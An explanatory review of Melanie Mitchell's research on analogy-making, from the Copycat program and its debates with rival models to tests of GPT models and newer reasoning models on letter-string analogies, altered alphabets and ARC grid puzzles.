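# Melanie Mitchell's research on analogy and abstraction, from Copycat to large language models

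## How Copycat makes analogies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has studied since the 1980s how people and machines make analogies. She came to the subject through Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and joined his laboratory at the University of Michigan as a graduate student. They worked closely for six years on a computer program named Copycat, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* (2021). Mitchell's 1993 book, *Analogy-Making as Perception*, gives the fullest description of the program. Copycat solves small puzzles about strings of letters, and researchers have since given the same kind of puzzle to large language models.

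Making an analogy here means seeing two situations as the same at some level and carrying a change or a conclusion from one to the other. This depends on abstraction, a description general enough to cover cases that differ in their surface details. In a typical letter-string problem, abc changes to abd, and the task is to change ijk in the same way. Almost everyone answers ijl. In *The Copycat Project*, a chapter of a 1995 book, Hofstadter and Mitchell explain that most people describe the change as "replace the rightmost letter by its alphabetic successor", which also works for ijk because it mentions neither c nor d. Other possible answers are ijd (replace the rightmost letter with d) and ijk (change every c to d, which leaves ijk as it is). Few people give these answers, and even those who do find them less compelling.

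The simple rule does not suit every string. If the target is ppqqrrss, replacing the rightmost letter with its successor gives ppqqrrst. Hofstadter and Mitchell (1988) observe in *Conceptual Slippage and Analogy-Making* that almost everybody finds this answer too rigid. The string looks like four pairs, so the rule ought to change the last pair and give ppqqrrtt. This requires replacing the concept "letter" with the related concept "group of letters". Swapping related concepts to make an analogy fit is called conceptual slippage, and an analogy without any slippage would be a plain identity.

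In *Analogy-Making as Perception*, Mitchell argues that making an analogy is a kind of perception. A solver given the string ppqqrrss has to find the pairs of letters in it, and comparing the string with abc is part of what makes the pairs worth finding. The solver therefore describes a situation and maps it onto another at the same time, and each process affects the other. Hofstadter and Mitchell took part of Copycat's design from Hearsay II, a speech-understanding program that built up an interpretation of an utterance in layers, starting from raw sound.

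### The parts of the program

Copycat starts a run with three strings of letters. Its only information about them is the identity of each letter and which letters are at the left and right ends. It must build everything else, using four components.

The **Slipnet** is a network of about 60 concepts that the designers put in by hand. It holds the 26 letters, a few small numbers, and notions such as successor, rightmost, group, sameness and opposite. Each concept has an activation, a number that measures its current relevance. Activation jumps when the program builds something that uses the concept, spreads to neighbouring concepts, and then decays.

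Each concept also has a fixed conceptual depth, which represents how far it is from what can be seen directly. The letter a is shallow, successor is deeper, and opposite is deeper still. Deep concepts lose their activation slowly, so they keep influencing the run once they become relevant. They also resist slippage more than shallow ones, on the theory that good analogies preserve deep concepts and let shallow ones change.

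Links join the concepts, and the shorter a link is, the more easily one concept slips into the other. Link lengths change during a run because many links have a label that is itself a concept in the network. For example, "opposite" labels both the link between left and right and the link between successor and predecessor. When "opposite" becomes active, all the links with that label shorten together, so evidence for one reversal makes other reversals more likely.

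Copycat builds its interpretation of the letter strings in the **Workspace**. A bond joins two neighbouring letters that are the same or consecutive in the alphabet. A run of bonds of the same kind can become a group, which the program can then treat as a single object. A bridge joins an object in one string to its counterpart in another, and records which concepts match exactly and which have to slip. When structures compete for the same letters, the stronger one usually wins.

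Small pieces of code called codelets do the building, each performing one tiny job. A scout codelet might estimate whether a bond between two adjacent r's looks promising. A later codelet checks how well that bond would fit with what already exists, and an effector codelet then builds it. Codelets wait in a pool, the **Coderack**, each with an urgency. The program draws one at random, with probability proportional to its urgency. If it always ran the most urgent codelet, the rest would never run, and an idea that looked poor early on would never get tested. Active concepts in the Slipnet add codelets that search for further instances of those concepts.

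**Temperature** is a number that controls how random every decision is. It starts high, falls as the program builds coherent structures, and rises again if they collapse. Hofstadter and Mitchell illustrate it with a codelet choosing between two objects, A and B, where A is exactly twice as salient as B. (Salience, which measures how strongly an object attracts codelets, is high for objects whose descriptions use active concepts and for objects with few connections to the rest.) At a middling temperature, the codelet is twice as likely to choose A, which gives A a two-thirds chance. At a very high temperature the chances are nearly equal, and at a very low one A's chance is well above two-thirds.

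Copycat's early estimates rest on almost no information, so they deserve little trust. In *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, Mitchell and Hofstadter contrast Copycat's temperature, which depends on how coherent the current interpretation is, with that of simulated annealing, an optimisation method that lowers the temperature on a fixed schedule. The designers realised only later that the final temperature could also serve as a rough grade for the answer, with lower temperatures indicating better answers.

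### One problem worked through

Suppose that aabc changes to aabd. What does ijkk change to?

The first codelets find small local facts. Bonds between the two k's and between the two a's tend to form quickly because the program has a built-in bias towards sameness. The bond between i and j takes longer. Soon aa and kk are groups. Other codelets compare aabc with aabd and fill in a template of the form "replace this by that". In the 1988 version, which Hofstadter and Mitchell documented step by step, a codelet picks the wording partly by chance but with a bias towards abstract descriptions. It usually produces "replace the rightmost letter by its successor" and only occasionally something as literal as "replace c by d".

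The answer now depends on which bridges Copycat ends up with. If the c in aabc corresponds to the last k in ijkk, nothing needs to slip, because both are rightmost letters. The rule applies unchanged and gives ijkl. Most people find this crude, since it splits a pair that plainly belongs together. If the c corresponds to the whole group kk, then "letter" has to slip to "group". The rule becomes "replace the rightmost group by its successor" and gives ijll, which many people are content with.

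But the answer ijll doesn't reflect the doubled a in aabc. The groups aa and kk are both pairs of identical letters, which favours a bridge between them, although aa is at the left end of its string and kk is at the right. To build that bridge, Copycat must let "leftmost" slip to "rightmost", which activates the concept "opposite". Because "opposite" is a deep concept, it stays active for a long time, and the links it labels shorten. Copycat can then easily match the c at the right end of aabc with the i at the left end of ijkk. "Successor" can also easily slip to "predecessor", because ijkk read backwards runs down the alphabet. The original rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", which changes the i to h and gives the answer hjkk.

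A solver who reverses left and right but keeps "successor" would answer jjkk. According to Hofstadter and Mitchell, few people who get that far stop there instead of going on to hjkk. In the plain problem, abc to abd and then ijk, the equivalent answer hjk would be "downright bizarre", because nothing in those strings gives a reason to match the a with the k. The Slipnet is identical at the start of both problems, so the doubled letters alone are enough to change which slippages are likely.

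### What Copycat answered, and what people answer

Because Copycat makes random choices, it gives different answers on different runs. In *The Right Concept at the Right Time*, Mitchell and Hofstadter (1990) report running it about 650 times on a harder problem, which asks what mrrjjj changes to if abc changes to abd. Most people say mrrkkk. A less obvious answer is mrrjjjj. The groups in mrrjjj have lengths one, two and three, which increase in order like the letters in abc, so raising the last length to four gives mrrjjjj.

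Copycat produced nine distinct answers. The most frequent was mrrkkk, with 291 runs. The table lists six of them, with the average final temperature of the runs.

| Answer | Final temperature | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| mrrkkk | 42 | the last group moves on one letter |
| mrrjjk | 52 | only the last letter moves on |
| mrrjjjj | 14 | the last group grows from three letters to four |
| mrrjkk | 49 | the last two j's count as a group |
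| nrrjjj | 40 | the c in abc corresponds to the m |
| mrrjjj | 65 | "replace every c by d", so nothing changes |

People tend to find mrrjjjj the most satisfying answer once someone points it out. It also had the most coherent structure by the program's own measure, with a figure of 14, though it was not the most frequent answer. Mitchell and Hofstadter conclude that an answer's obviousness and elegance are independent. The measure is rough, however, since the odd answer nrrjjj finished at 40, slightly better than mrrkkk, which most people choose.

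Mitchell and Hofstadter warn against strictly comparing how often Copycat and people give each answer, since they did not set out to model how people handle letters in particular. They were interested in how the program could reach very strange answers yet almost always avoided them. Burns and Holyoak did make the comparison in *Competing Models of Analogy* (1994). They report that over a thousand runs on the target kji, Copycat's three most common answers were kjh, kjj and lji. College students given the same problem favoured the same three, though they also gave many others.

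Copycat did less well on the target xyz, a problem meant to call for insight. Z has no successor, and the designers ruled out wrapping round to a, so the obvious answer fails and the solver has to rethink. The designers admired the answer wyz, which treats the end of the alphabet as a mirror image of its beginning. Copycat gave xyd most often and wyz second most often, while human volunteers who were told not to answer xya gave wyz most often.

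### Could one model the mapping on its own?

Hofstadter and his colleagues also used Copycat to argue against other analogy programs, whose developers replied. Their main target was the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), which implements the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of analogy. SME takes two situations already written out as lists of statements. It pairs statements that share a relation, discards pairings that would match one item in one situation with two in the other, and favours the interpretation that preserves the largest connected system of relations. Hofstadter and his colleagues objected that this leaves out the hard part, because whoever wrote the lists had already decided what mattered. They held that perceiving a situation and mapping it onto another cannot be separated, even in principle.

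Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, replied that processes can depend on each other and still be distinct. Biologists have learned a great deal by studying the lungs and the circulation separately, even though the two depend on each other. They pointed out that Mitchell's own book divides Copycat into parts that build descriptions and parts that compare them. They also offered a working counterexample, Phineas, a program that builds representations as it goes but uses SME as a separate module for mapping. In one example, Phineas receives a description of a hot brick cooling in water and has no theory of heat. It retrieves an earlier case in which liquid flowed until two pressures were equal, maps one case onto the other, and proposes a new process of heat flow. It then uses its background knowledge to work out what the heat could flow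 through, and maps again.

This is a good answer to the claim of inseparability "in principle", which looks too strong. It doesn't refute the milder claim that what people notice in a situation depends on what they compare it with, which Forbus and colleagues accept. They cite an experiment in which people said a drawing of an ambiguous figure had three prongs when they compared it with a three-pronged figure, and four when they compared it with a four-pronged one.

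Their other main complaint was that Copycat is inflexible, because it can make only the slippages that its designers foresaw and weighted. Forbus and colleagues ask whether, if abc changes to abd, "Mercury, Venus, Earth" should change to "Mercury, Venus, Mars" or "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter". SME could choose Mars if it had the order of the planets and the order of the alphabet as separate pieces of knowledge. Copycat would need somebody to have linked the two orderings in advance. It also cannot recall past situations that resemble the present one, which these critics consider a large part of the purpose of analogy. They compare Copycat with the computer-vision programs of the 1970s that worked on perfect line drawings of blocks and often failed on anything else.

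Hofstadter and Mitchell meant the letters in Copycat's small world to stand for something more general. Successorship represents any relation other than sameness, such as "parent of" or "neighbour of", and a group like abc represents any cluster held together by such a relation, such as a family. They left out the shapes and sounds of letters, the words they spell, and arithmetic (such as the fact that t comes eleven letters after i), because none of it would carry over to other subjects. They liken this simplification to physics, where one studies motion without friction first.

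That is a reasonable way to start a research programme, but it depends on the approach extending to other domains, which Copycat itself could not show. The charge of hand-coding is also fair, but it applies to both camps. Copycat's designers wrote its concepts by hand and left the program to describe each situation, whereas users of SME often wrote the descriptions themselves. Forbus and colleagues concede that some of those descriptions were thin.

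Burns and Holyoak ran a more direct test by giving Copycat's letter-string problems to a rival program, ACME, which sets up a network of possible correspondences between two situations and lets it settle into the most coherent set. In the 1993 book, Mitchell had criticised ACME as psychologically implausible, since it considers every mapping the syntax allows, and as dependent on rigid descriptions that lack meaning. Given only the concepts in the Slipnet, ACME built a network of 421 units and 4,463 links for the target kji and settled on kjh, the standard answer. It could also produce kjj, lji and even kjl, which a few people give but nobody has reported from Copycat. For every answer except kjh, however, Burns and Holyoak had to either tell the program which correspondences to presume or delete part of the description. Copycat reaches such readings without this help. The experiment shows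 that ACME's format can express these answers, but not that ACME would produce them unaided.

Both sides agreed that Copycat learns nothing. Links in its network stretch and shrink during a run, but the network returns to the same state before the next one and never gains a new concept. Hofstadter and Mitchell acknowledge this and say they aimed for a different sort of learning, the adaptation of existing concepts to a new context. Forbus and colleagues cite experiments by Burns in which earlier letter-string problems changed the answers people preferred on later ones, an effect that a program with no memory between runs cannot reproduce.

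Copycat also cannot explain why one answer is better than another. It ends with a string and a temperature, and it keeps no record of how it got there. Marshall (1999) extended the program to address this problem in *Metacat*, a dissertation that Hofstadter supervised. Metacat stores past answers and records its own processing, so it can compare two answers by the ideas behind them. It can also detect when it keeps repeating a failed attempt, and try something else. Its explanations were not always good. Marshall lists implausible rules and poor characterisations of answers among the program's faults, and one example is a misleading justification of hjkk.

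## Testing language models on letter-string analogies

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Books and web pages discuss Copycat's letter-string problems, so the training text may include many of them. The answer ijl therefore doesn't show whether a model worked out a general rule or continued a pattern from its training text.

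### From a first trial to a claim of emergent reasoning

In the summer of 2020, Mitchell tried some Copycat problems on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. GPT-3 did badly at first, but began to give right answers after other people pointed out that it needed spaces between the letters. Some prominent Twitter users took this as evidence of human-like thought, which Mitchell considered unjustified after such a scattershot test. Her *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies?* describes the more systematic trial that followed, in which she ran each problem five times.

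Without a solved example in the prompt, GPT-3 could not even change pqr to pqs. After one example it solved a three-letter problem on all five runs but failed when the target string was longer. It needed three examples of different lengths to handle a longer string reliably. It never produced answers like Copycat's mrrjjjj, which depend on the lengths of the groups. Yet it extended sststu to sststuv every time, which requires dividing the string into s, st, stu.

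Mitchell objected that needing solved examples defeats the purpose, because people make analogies without first studying analogies. The examples also made GPT-3's successes hard to interpret, because it might have been copying the pattern of the earlier answers rather than carrying over the change. Mitchell did not test this possibility.

A later version of GPT-3 no longer needed the examples. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared it with people on four kinds of problem:

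- letter strings, including some that carry a change from letters to words, such as "cold cool warm"
- digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids with a missing entry (if the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, the answer is 6)
- verbal analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to what?"
- short stories, where the solver picks which of two stories is more analogous to a third

On the letter strings, GPT-3's odds of a right answer were 1.76 times those of 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 and the students also tended to do worse on the same kinds of letter string, with a correlation of 0.7 across problem types. On the digit matrices, GPT-3's odds were 1.88 times those of 40 students when the solver had to produce the answer. GPT-3 matched or beat the human scores on three of four sets of verbal analogies, where those scores came from online participants and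 existing data. Students clearly did better than GPT-3 on the stories, and 15 of the 54 made no mistakes.

Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had an "emergent" ability to reason by analogy, meaning one that nobody had trained it for directly. They had invented the digit matrices for the study, so they argued that GPT-3 could not have memorised them. They also reported that GPT-3 did worse on letter strings when they changed the wording of the prompt, and that it had no lasting memory from which to retrieve an old situation that resembled a new one. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated several of the tests with the openly available model Mixtral-8x7B and confirmed the effects on digit matrices. Their replication is also titled *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

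### Changing the alphabet

Critics doubted that the letter strings were new to GPT-3, so they turned to counterfactual tasks. A counterfactual task is a familiar task with one assumption changed, so that memorised patterns no longer help. Suppose that l and q swap places in the alphabet, so that part of it now runs i, j, k, q, m. If abc changes to abd, then ijk should change to ijq, because q now follows k. A solver that applies the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor" to the new alphabet will find this answer, while one that relies on the familiar order will answer ijl. People have to take the same test, because the altered problems might be harder for everyone.

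Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, a reply to Webb and colleagues, shuffled the entire alphabet and also made the step bigger, so that abcd became abcf instead of abce. With both changes, GPT-3 got fewer than one in ten right on four of the six kinds of problem. Its accuracy held up only when it had to delete a repeated letter or sort the letters into order, which it could do using only letters already in the string. The 121 students who took the test remained accurate throughout. In the first version of the paper, which tested only GPT-3, Hodel and West found that the bigger step alone, in the ordinary alphabet, cut accuracy to about 30% on extending a sequence and below 20% on replacing the first letter with an earlier one.

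In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), Martha Lewis, then at the University of Bristol, and Mitchell reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, making seven different alphabets for each number. They also made two alphabets out of symbols that are not letters. They recruited 136 people online, gave each of them 14 problems, and gave the same problems to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

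Across all the alphabets, people solved an average of 75% of the problems, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models' accuracy fell on alphabets with reordered letters and fell sharply again on alphabets made of symbols.

Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models could follow an altered alphabet by asking which letter came after a given one. GPT-4 was right at least 99% of the time, so it could find the next letter when asked only for that. GPT-3.5 had more trouble naming the preceding letter. In alphabets with two letters moved, it was right in only 49% of the cases that involved a moved letter.

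People and the models also made different kinds of errors. Among people's errors, 39% followed another rule that fitted the example, such as "replace the last letter with e", which turns ijkl into ijke. The same was true of 22% of GPT-4's errors and 6% of GPT-3's. Both models sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, as one would expect from a system relying on its training text.

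Lewis and Mitchell also found that people did better than the GPT models on the ordinary alphabet, contrary to the earlier study. The models' scores were roughly the same as before, so the comparison changed mainly because the new participants did better than the Los Angeles students. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that the procedure or the pool of participants might explain this difference.

### Harder strings, grids and stories

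In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) extended the work. The journal version (2025) replaced "Large Language Models" in the title with "GPT Models", which fits the evidence better because they tested only OpenAI's models.

They now had 263 participants for the letter strings and added problems in which the target differs from the example in further ways. Its letters may be doubled, reversed, interleaved with x's or replaced by numbers. Many of these problems require conceptual slippage, as when "letter" has to become "group of letters". The table gives the percentage of correct answers across all alphabets, by how many of these differences a problem has.

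| Solver | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75 | 36 | 32 | 26 |
| GPT-3 | 49 | 33 | 19 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 18 | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 45 | 27 | 22 | 20 |

The last two columns exclude the symbol alphabets. GPT-3's figure for one difference also excludes them because OpenAI had withdrawn the model by then.

People have a large lead only in the first column, on problems that need little or no slippage. On the problems closest to what Copycat was built to study, most people also missed the expected answer. An answer counts as right if it matches the one Webb and colleagues chose as the most abstract. Lewis and Mitchell adopted this convention but noted that letter-string problems have no single correct answer, so some of the low scores may reflect a different choice of rule.

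GPT-4 solved 81% of the digit matrices and people solved 72% when the blank was in its usual place at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank to a random position, GPT-4 fell to 48%, while the people who got this version scored 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference for GPT-4 or for people. GPT-3.5's scores were within a percentage point of GPT-4's in all three conditions.

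The result with symbols is evidence against a simple memorisation explanation, since grids of arbitrary symbols are presumably as rare in training text as shuffled alphabets. However, the symbol grids left out rules based on counting up or down, because symbols have no natural order. The drop in performance when the blank was moved is harder to excuse, because GPT-4 could identify the blank's position in all nine places on a simple grid, yet often failed to fill it. This may be because GPT-4 was trained to continue text, which helps with a blank at the end but less with one in the middle, which has to be worked out from what comes after it.

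Lewis and Mitchell used the same 18 story problems as Webb and colleagues. In one, a mule suspects that some pears are rotten, wants to find out, cannot reach them and is disappointed. In the analogous story, a girl suspects that some records are bad, wants to buy them to check, and cannot afford them. In the other story, she wants the records, cannot afford them, and only then decides that they are probably boring. The two stories about the girl have the same characters and objects but different causal relations.

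GPT-4 chose correctly all 18 times when the right story came first, and 13 times when it came second. The 245 human participants were right 78% of the time in either order. When Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the right story so that its sentences no longer resembled the original's one by one, GPT-4 dropped from 86% to 72% and people from 78% to 70%. They note that 18 stories are too few to tell whether GPT-4's accuracy fell more than people's. GPT-4 also scored at least as well as people overall in both versions, so the main evidence of weakness here is the effect of order.

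### Is the difficulty only counting?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) offered a different explanation for language models' errors on the altered alphabets. They argued that these problems also require counting positions along an unfamiliar list, which language models do badly. A model might understand the analogy and still fail because it miscounts.

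They tested this on Hodel and West's shuffled alphabet, with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In one problem, qahv changes to qahm and the target is kwbf. GPT-4 wrote code to look up each letter's position, and found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to position 17. It then moved the f two places along to get kwbt. Nobody had told it to use code or told it that positions mattered. GPT-4 did about equally well with a second shuffled alphabet that the researchers had just made up.

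In the published version of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) add controls and report that GPT-4 without code got 21.7% right. The version that can run code got 22.5% when told not to run any, but did not differ significantly from people when allowed to. GPT-4 did somewhat better when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, but stayed well below people. It was right only 10.8% of the time when asked directly how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet.

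This is good evidence that counting caused many of the failures, but the 2024 results by problem type show that counting doesn't account for all of them. With code, GPT-4 missed 1 of 20 problems that asked for a later last letter, 4 of 20 that asked for an earlier first letter, and 9 of 20 that asked it to extend a sequence. Those nine fit the counting explanation well, because they all involved a step of two that GPT-4 had not used code to measure.

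But GPT-4 missed 14 of 20 sorting problems and all 20 problems that involved repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. Webb and colleagues point out that many of these answers followed a valid alternative rule, such as "swap the second and fourth letters" instead of "sort". That makes the errors more reasonable, and people make similar ones. It also means that GPT-4 often chose the more literal description even with the counting done for it, and letter-string problems are meant in large part to test whether a solver prefers the abstract one.

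Lewis and Mitchell reject the premise that the problems require counting. To see that n follows t in a shuffled alphabet, one needs only the list and the idea of a successor, not the knowledge that t is the ninth letter. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately kept arithmetic out of the letter-string domain, so a solution that turns letters into numbers misses the point of the domain.

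Their argument is strong for steps of one, where GPT-4 passed the next-letter check almost perfectly. It is weaker for Hodel and West's steps of two, where some counting is hard to avoid and Webb and colleagues found that people also did worse. Passing the check also doesn't guarantee that a model can find a successor while working out the rule, especially if it has to answer immediately. Counting along an alphabet has no obvious bearing on the moved blank in the digit matrices or on the order of the stories. Webb and colleagues did not try code on the symbol alphabets.

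The code experiment rules out the view that GPT-4 could solve only problems resembling its training text. But it doesn't contradict Lewis and Mitchell's narrower finding that these models, given a simple prompt and no tools, lost accuracy after changes that hardly affected people.

### Newer models

GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now obsolete, and Lewis and Mitchell left tests of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, to future work. A non-exhaustive search found no tests of 2025 or 2026 reasoning models on altered alphabets. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, a review from May 2026, still relies on the GPT-3 to GPT-4 results for letter strings. Reasoning models may well solve these problems easily, because they can write out an alphabet and step along it.

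The closest evidence comes from matrix puzzles. In *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) gave these puzzles to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Its accuracy fell from 80.6% on the standard version to 23.2% on a harder one that imitates unreliable perception. The accuracy of a program that combines neural networks with explicit rules fell only from 98.6% to 88.0%.

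*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports tests of two small open models on letter strings in the ordinary alphabet. After two solved examples, the models could mostly replace a last letter with its successor, but replacing a first letter with its predecessor was harder. One model, Gemma, always copied the unchanged last letter correctly but produced the right new first letter only 23.6% of the time. This fits the suggestion that finding the new letter is a separate difficulty from seeing which letter should change.

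*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested more capable models on riddles, including versions altered to remove the trick. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 98.8% of the ordinary riddles right but only 30.1% of the altered ones. It reasoned as if there were a trick on 78% of the altered riddles, compared with 68% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and only 3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini did reason this way on nearly all the ordinary riddles, which do have a trick.

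## Testing whether models grasp the concepts behind grid puzzles

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles that use coloured grids instead of letters. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and in each pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, called the test grid. An answer is correct only if every cell is right, and output accuracy is the share of correct answers.

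Chollet left language and other learned symbols out of the puzzles so that a model could gain little from its training text. A solver needs only basic ideas about objects, small numbers and geometry, such as symmetry or one thing lying inside another. Language models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. For example, the row 2 1 0 1 means red, blue, black, blue. The digits are arbitrary labels that a person looking at the coloured grid never sees.

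### Ten puzzles for every concept

A solver that gets one ARC puzzle right may have used the concept behind it or reached the answer another way. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) addressed this in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* by building many easy puzzles around the same concept. They chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and made ten puzzles for each by hand. Each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480.

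In one of the ten puzzles on sameness, the rule is to keep only the objects that share a shape, and in another it is to keep the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a grey line splits the grid in two, and the rule is to copy both halves if they match but only the left half if they differ. A shortcut might work on one puzzle but is unlikely to work on most of the ten.

In 2023, people got 91% of the test grids right, with three guesses at each. The program that had won a 2020 ARC competition got 52% by searching through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations, and GPT-4 got at most 25%. Many of the human mistakes were near misses; one participant, for example, correctly copied an object into a rectangle but deleted the original. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev then gave GPT-4 fuller instructions and a solved example, which raised its score to 33% (*Comparing Humans,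 GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, 2023). They also tested GPT-4V, a version that accepts images, on 48 especially simple puzzles. It solved at most 25% of them, compared with 69% for GPT-4 on text and 95% for people.

### Right answers from unintended rules

After the 2024 ARC competition, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 88% on ARC at its high-effort setting. Mitchell's group asked whether such models had found the rules the puzzle designers intended. Their paper, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), first appeared in October 2025 under a different title. In the current title, performance means the score on a test, and competence means the general ability the test is meant to measure.

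The team gave the 480 ConceptARC test grids to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received them as text or as images, with or without the ability to run Python code. Each model had to return a grid and state its rule in words. The human data came from the 2023 study, whose participants saw images and explained their rule after answering correctly. The table gives output accuracy in per cent on the first attempt, with the models at medium reasoning effort.

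| Solver | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73 | – |

On text, then, o3 did slightly better than people. Claude's 60.2% rises to 72.5% if one accepts right grids in the wrong format.

The team sorted the stated rules into three classes. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle was built to test. An unintended rule also fits the examples but relies on a different pattern. A wrong rule does not fit the examples.

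In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. A human participant wrote this rule, and Claude gave it in different words. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the digit that stands for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule happened to fit all the examples but produced the wrong output for the test grid. o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which did not fit every example.

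Unintended rules can also lead to right answers. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude found the digits that occurred least often and chose the second smallest, which happened to be the right colour.

When o3 received the puzzles as text and could use Python, it gave an unintended rule for 20.9% of its correct grids and a wrong rule for 6.3%, a total of about 27%. The total was also about 27% for Gemini, compared with about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. The models referred to cells, rows and values in their rules more often than people did, and to objects and shapes less often.

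Beger and colleagues don't count unintended rules as errors, but o3's grids were less accurate when it stated one. Based on their percentages, its grid was right about 55% of the time in those cases, compared with about 96% when it stated the intended rule.

The gap between o3's 27% and the human 7% is uncertain because the team could not classify about 19% of the human rules for right answers, which were unclear, unresponsive or missing. Excluding those rules raises the human figure to about 9%. If all of them were unintended or wrong, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That extreme is unlikely, but the true figure could be well above 7%.

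People also saw colours where the models read digits, so they could not have used the numerical order that misled Gemini. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take similar shortcuts if they had to work from digits, which nobody had tested. They reply that they are challenging others' use of high scores on this same digit format as evidence of humanlike abstraction. That reply is fair, but it doesn't establish a general difference between people and models.

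Classifying the rules also relied on human judgement. Four people independently classified 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time on average. The rule a model stated may not be the one it used, although it matched the grid the model produced in over 90% of the cases checked. The models' rules also varied between runs. Each model attempted 48 test grids three times, and its rule fell into the same class all three times in only a little over half the cases.

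The gap reversed on images, where the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right output. With Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the test grids but produced the right output for only 29.2%. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% and got 5.8% right. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or the position of an object, so they could describe the change without reproducing it. Output accuracy therefore overestimated the models' ability to abstract on text and underestimated it on images.

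In a preliminary experiment, the team also replaced the digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as ? and &. This leaves the rule intact, as reordering the alphabet does in letter-string problems. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. Beger and colleagues conclude that the model had adapted too closely to the usual digits during training. The result fits that explanation, but the symbols might also be harder for the model to read for some other reason.

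### Five uses of one rule

Someone who understands a rule can usually do more with it than apply it once. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, built a benchmark on this idea. Its name refers to "Potemkin understanding", other researchers' term for a model that passes the standard questions about a concept but fails closely related ones that a person who understood it would pass. For each of 400 public ARC puzzles, a model has to do five things, each in a fresh session:

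- **definition**: write a Python program that carries out the rule
- **classification**: judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule, with no mistakes
- **constrained generation**: invent a new pair that follows the rule
- **editing**: repair a pair that breaks the rule
- **inversion**: take an output grid and find an input that would produce it

For each puzzle, one program generates new examples and another computes the right output, so nobody has to judge the answers by hand. The table shows the results in per cent. The last column is the product of a model's five separate scores, which is how often it would succeed on all five tasks if success on one were unrelated to success on another.

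| Model | Output accuracy | All five tasks | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 8.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 20.1 |

The scores fall from 63–89% to 21–58% when a model must complete all five tasks. The models' ranking also changes. Kimi has the lowest output accuracy, but it completes all five tasks nearly twice as often as MiniMax and about as often as Claude.

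Much of the fall comes from requiring success on every task. A model that passes each of five unrelated tests 80% of the time will pass all five only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Every model did better than this calculation predicts, since a puzzle that is easy in one task tends to be easy in the others. The fall is evidence against the idea that a model either has a rule completely or lacks it, but it could come from occasional slips just as well as from a failure to apply the rule in a new way.

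Beger and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five tasks. Trying each task once exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for repeating a single task five times. Varying the tasks therefore exposed some additional failures, but most would have appeared through repetition alone. Without constrained generation, the difference almost disappears, at 15.0% against 14.4%.

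The team also looked at cases where a model had written a program that solved the puzzle's examples and test grid. When the model gave a wrong answer on another task, its program's output matched that answer only 21.1% of the time. Beger and colleagues take this as direct evidence that models give answers that contradict rules they have stated correctly.

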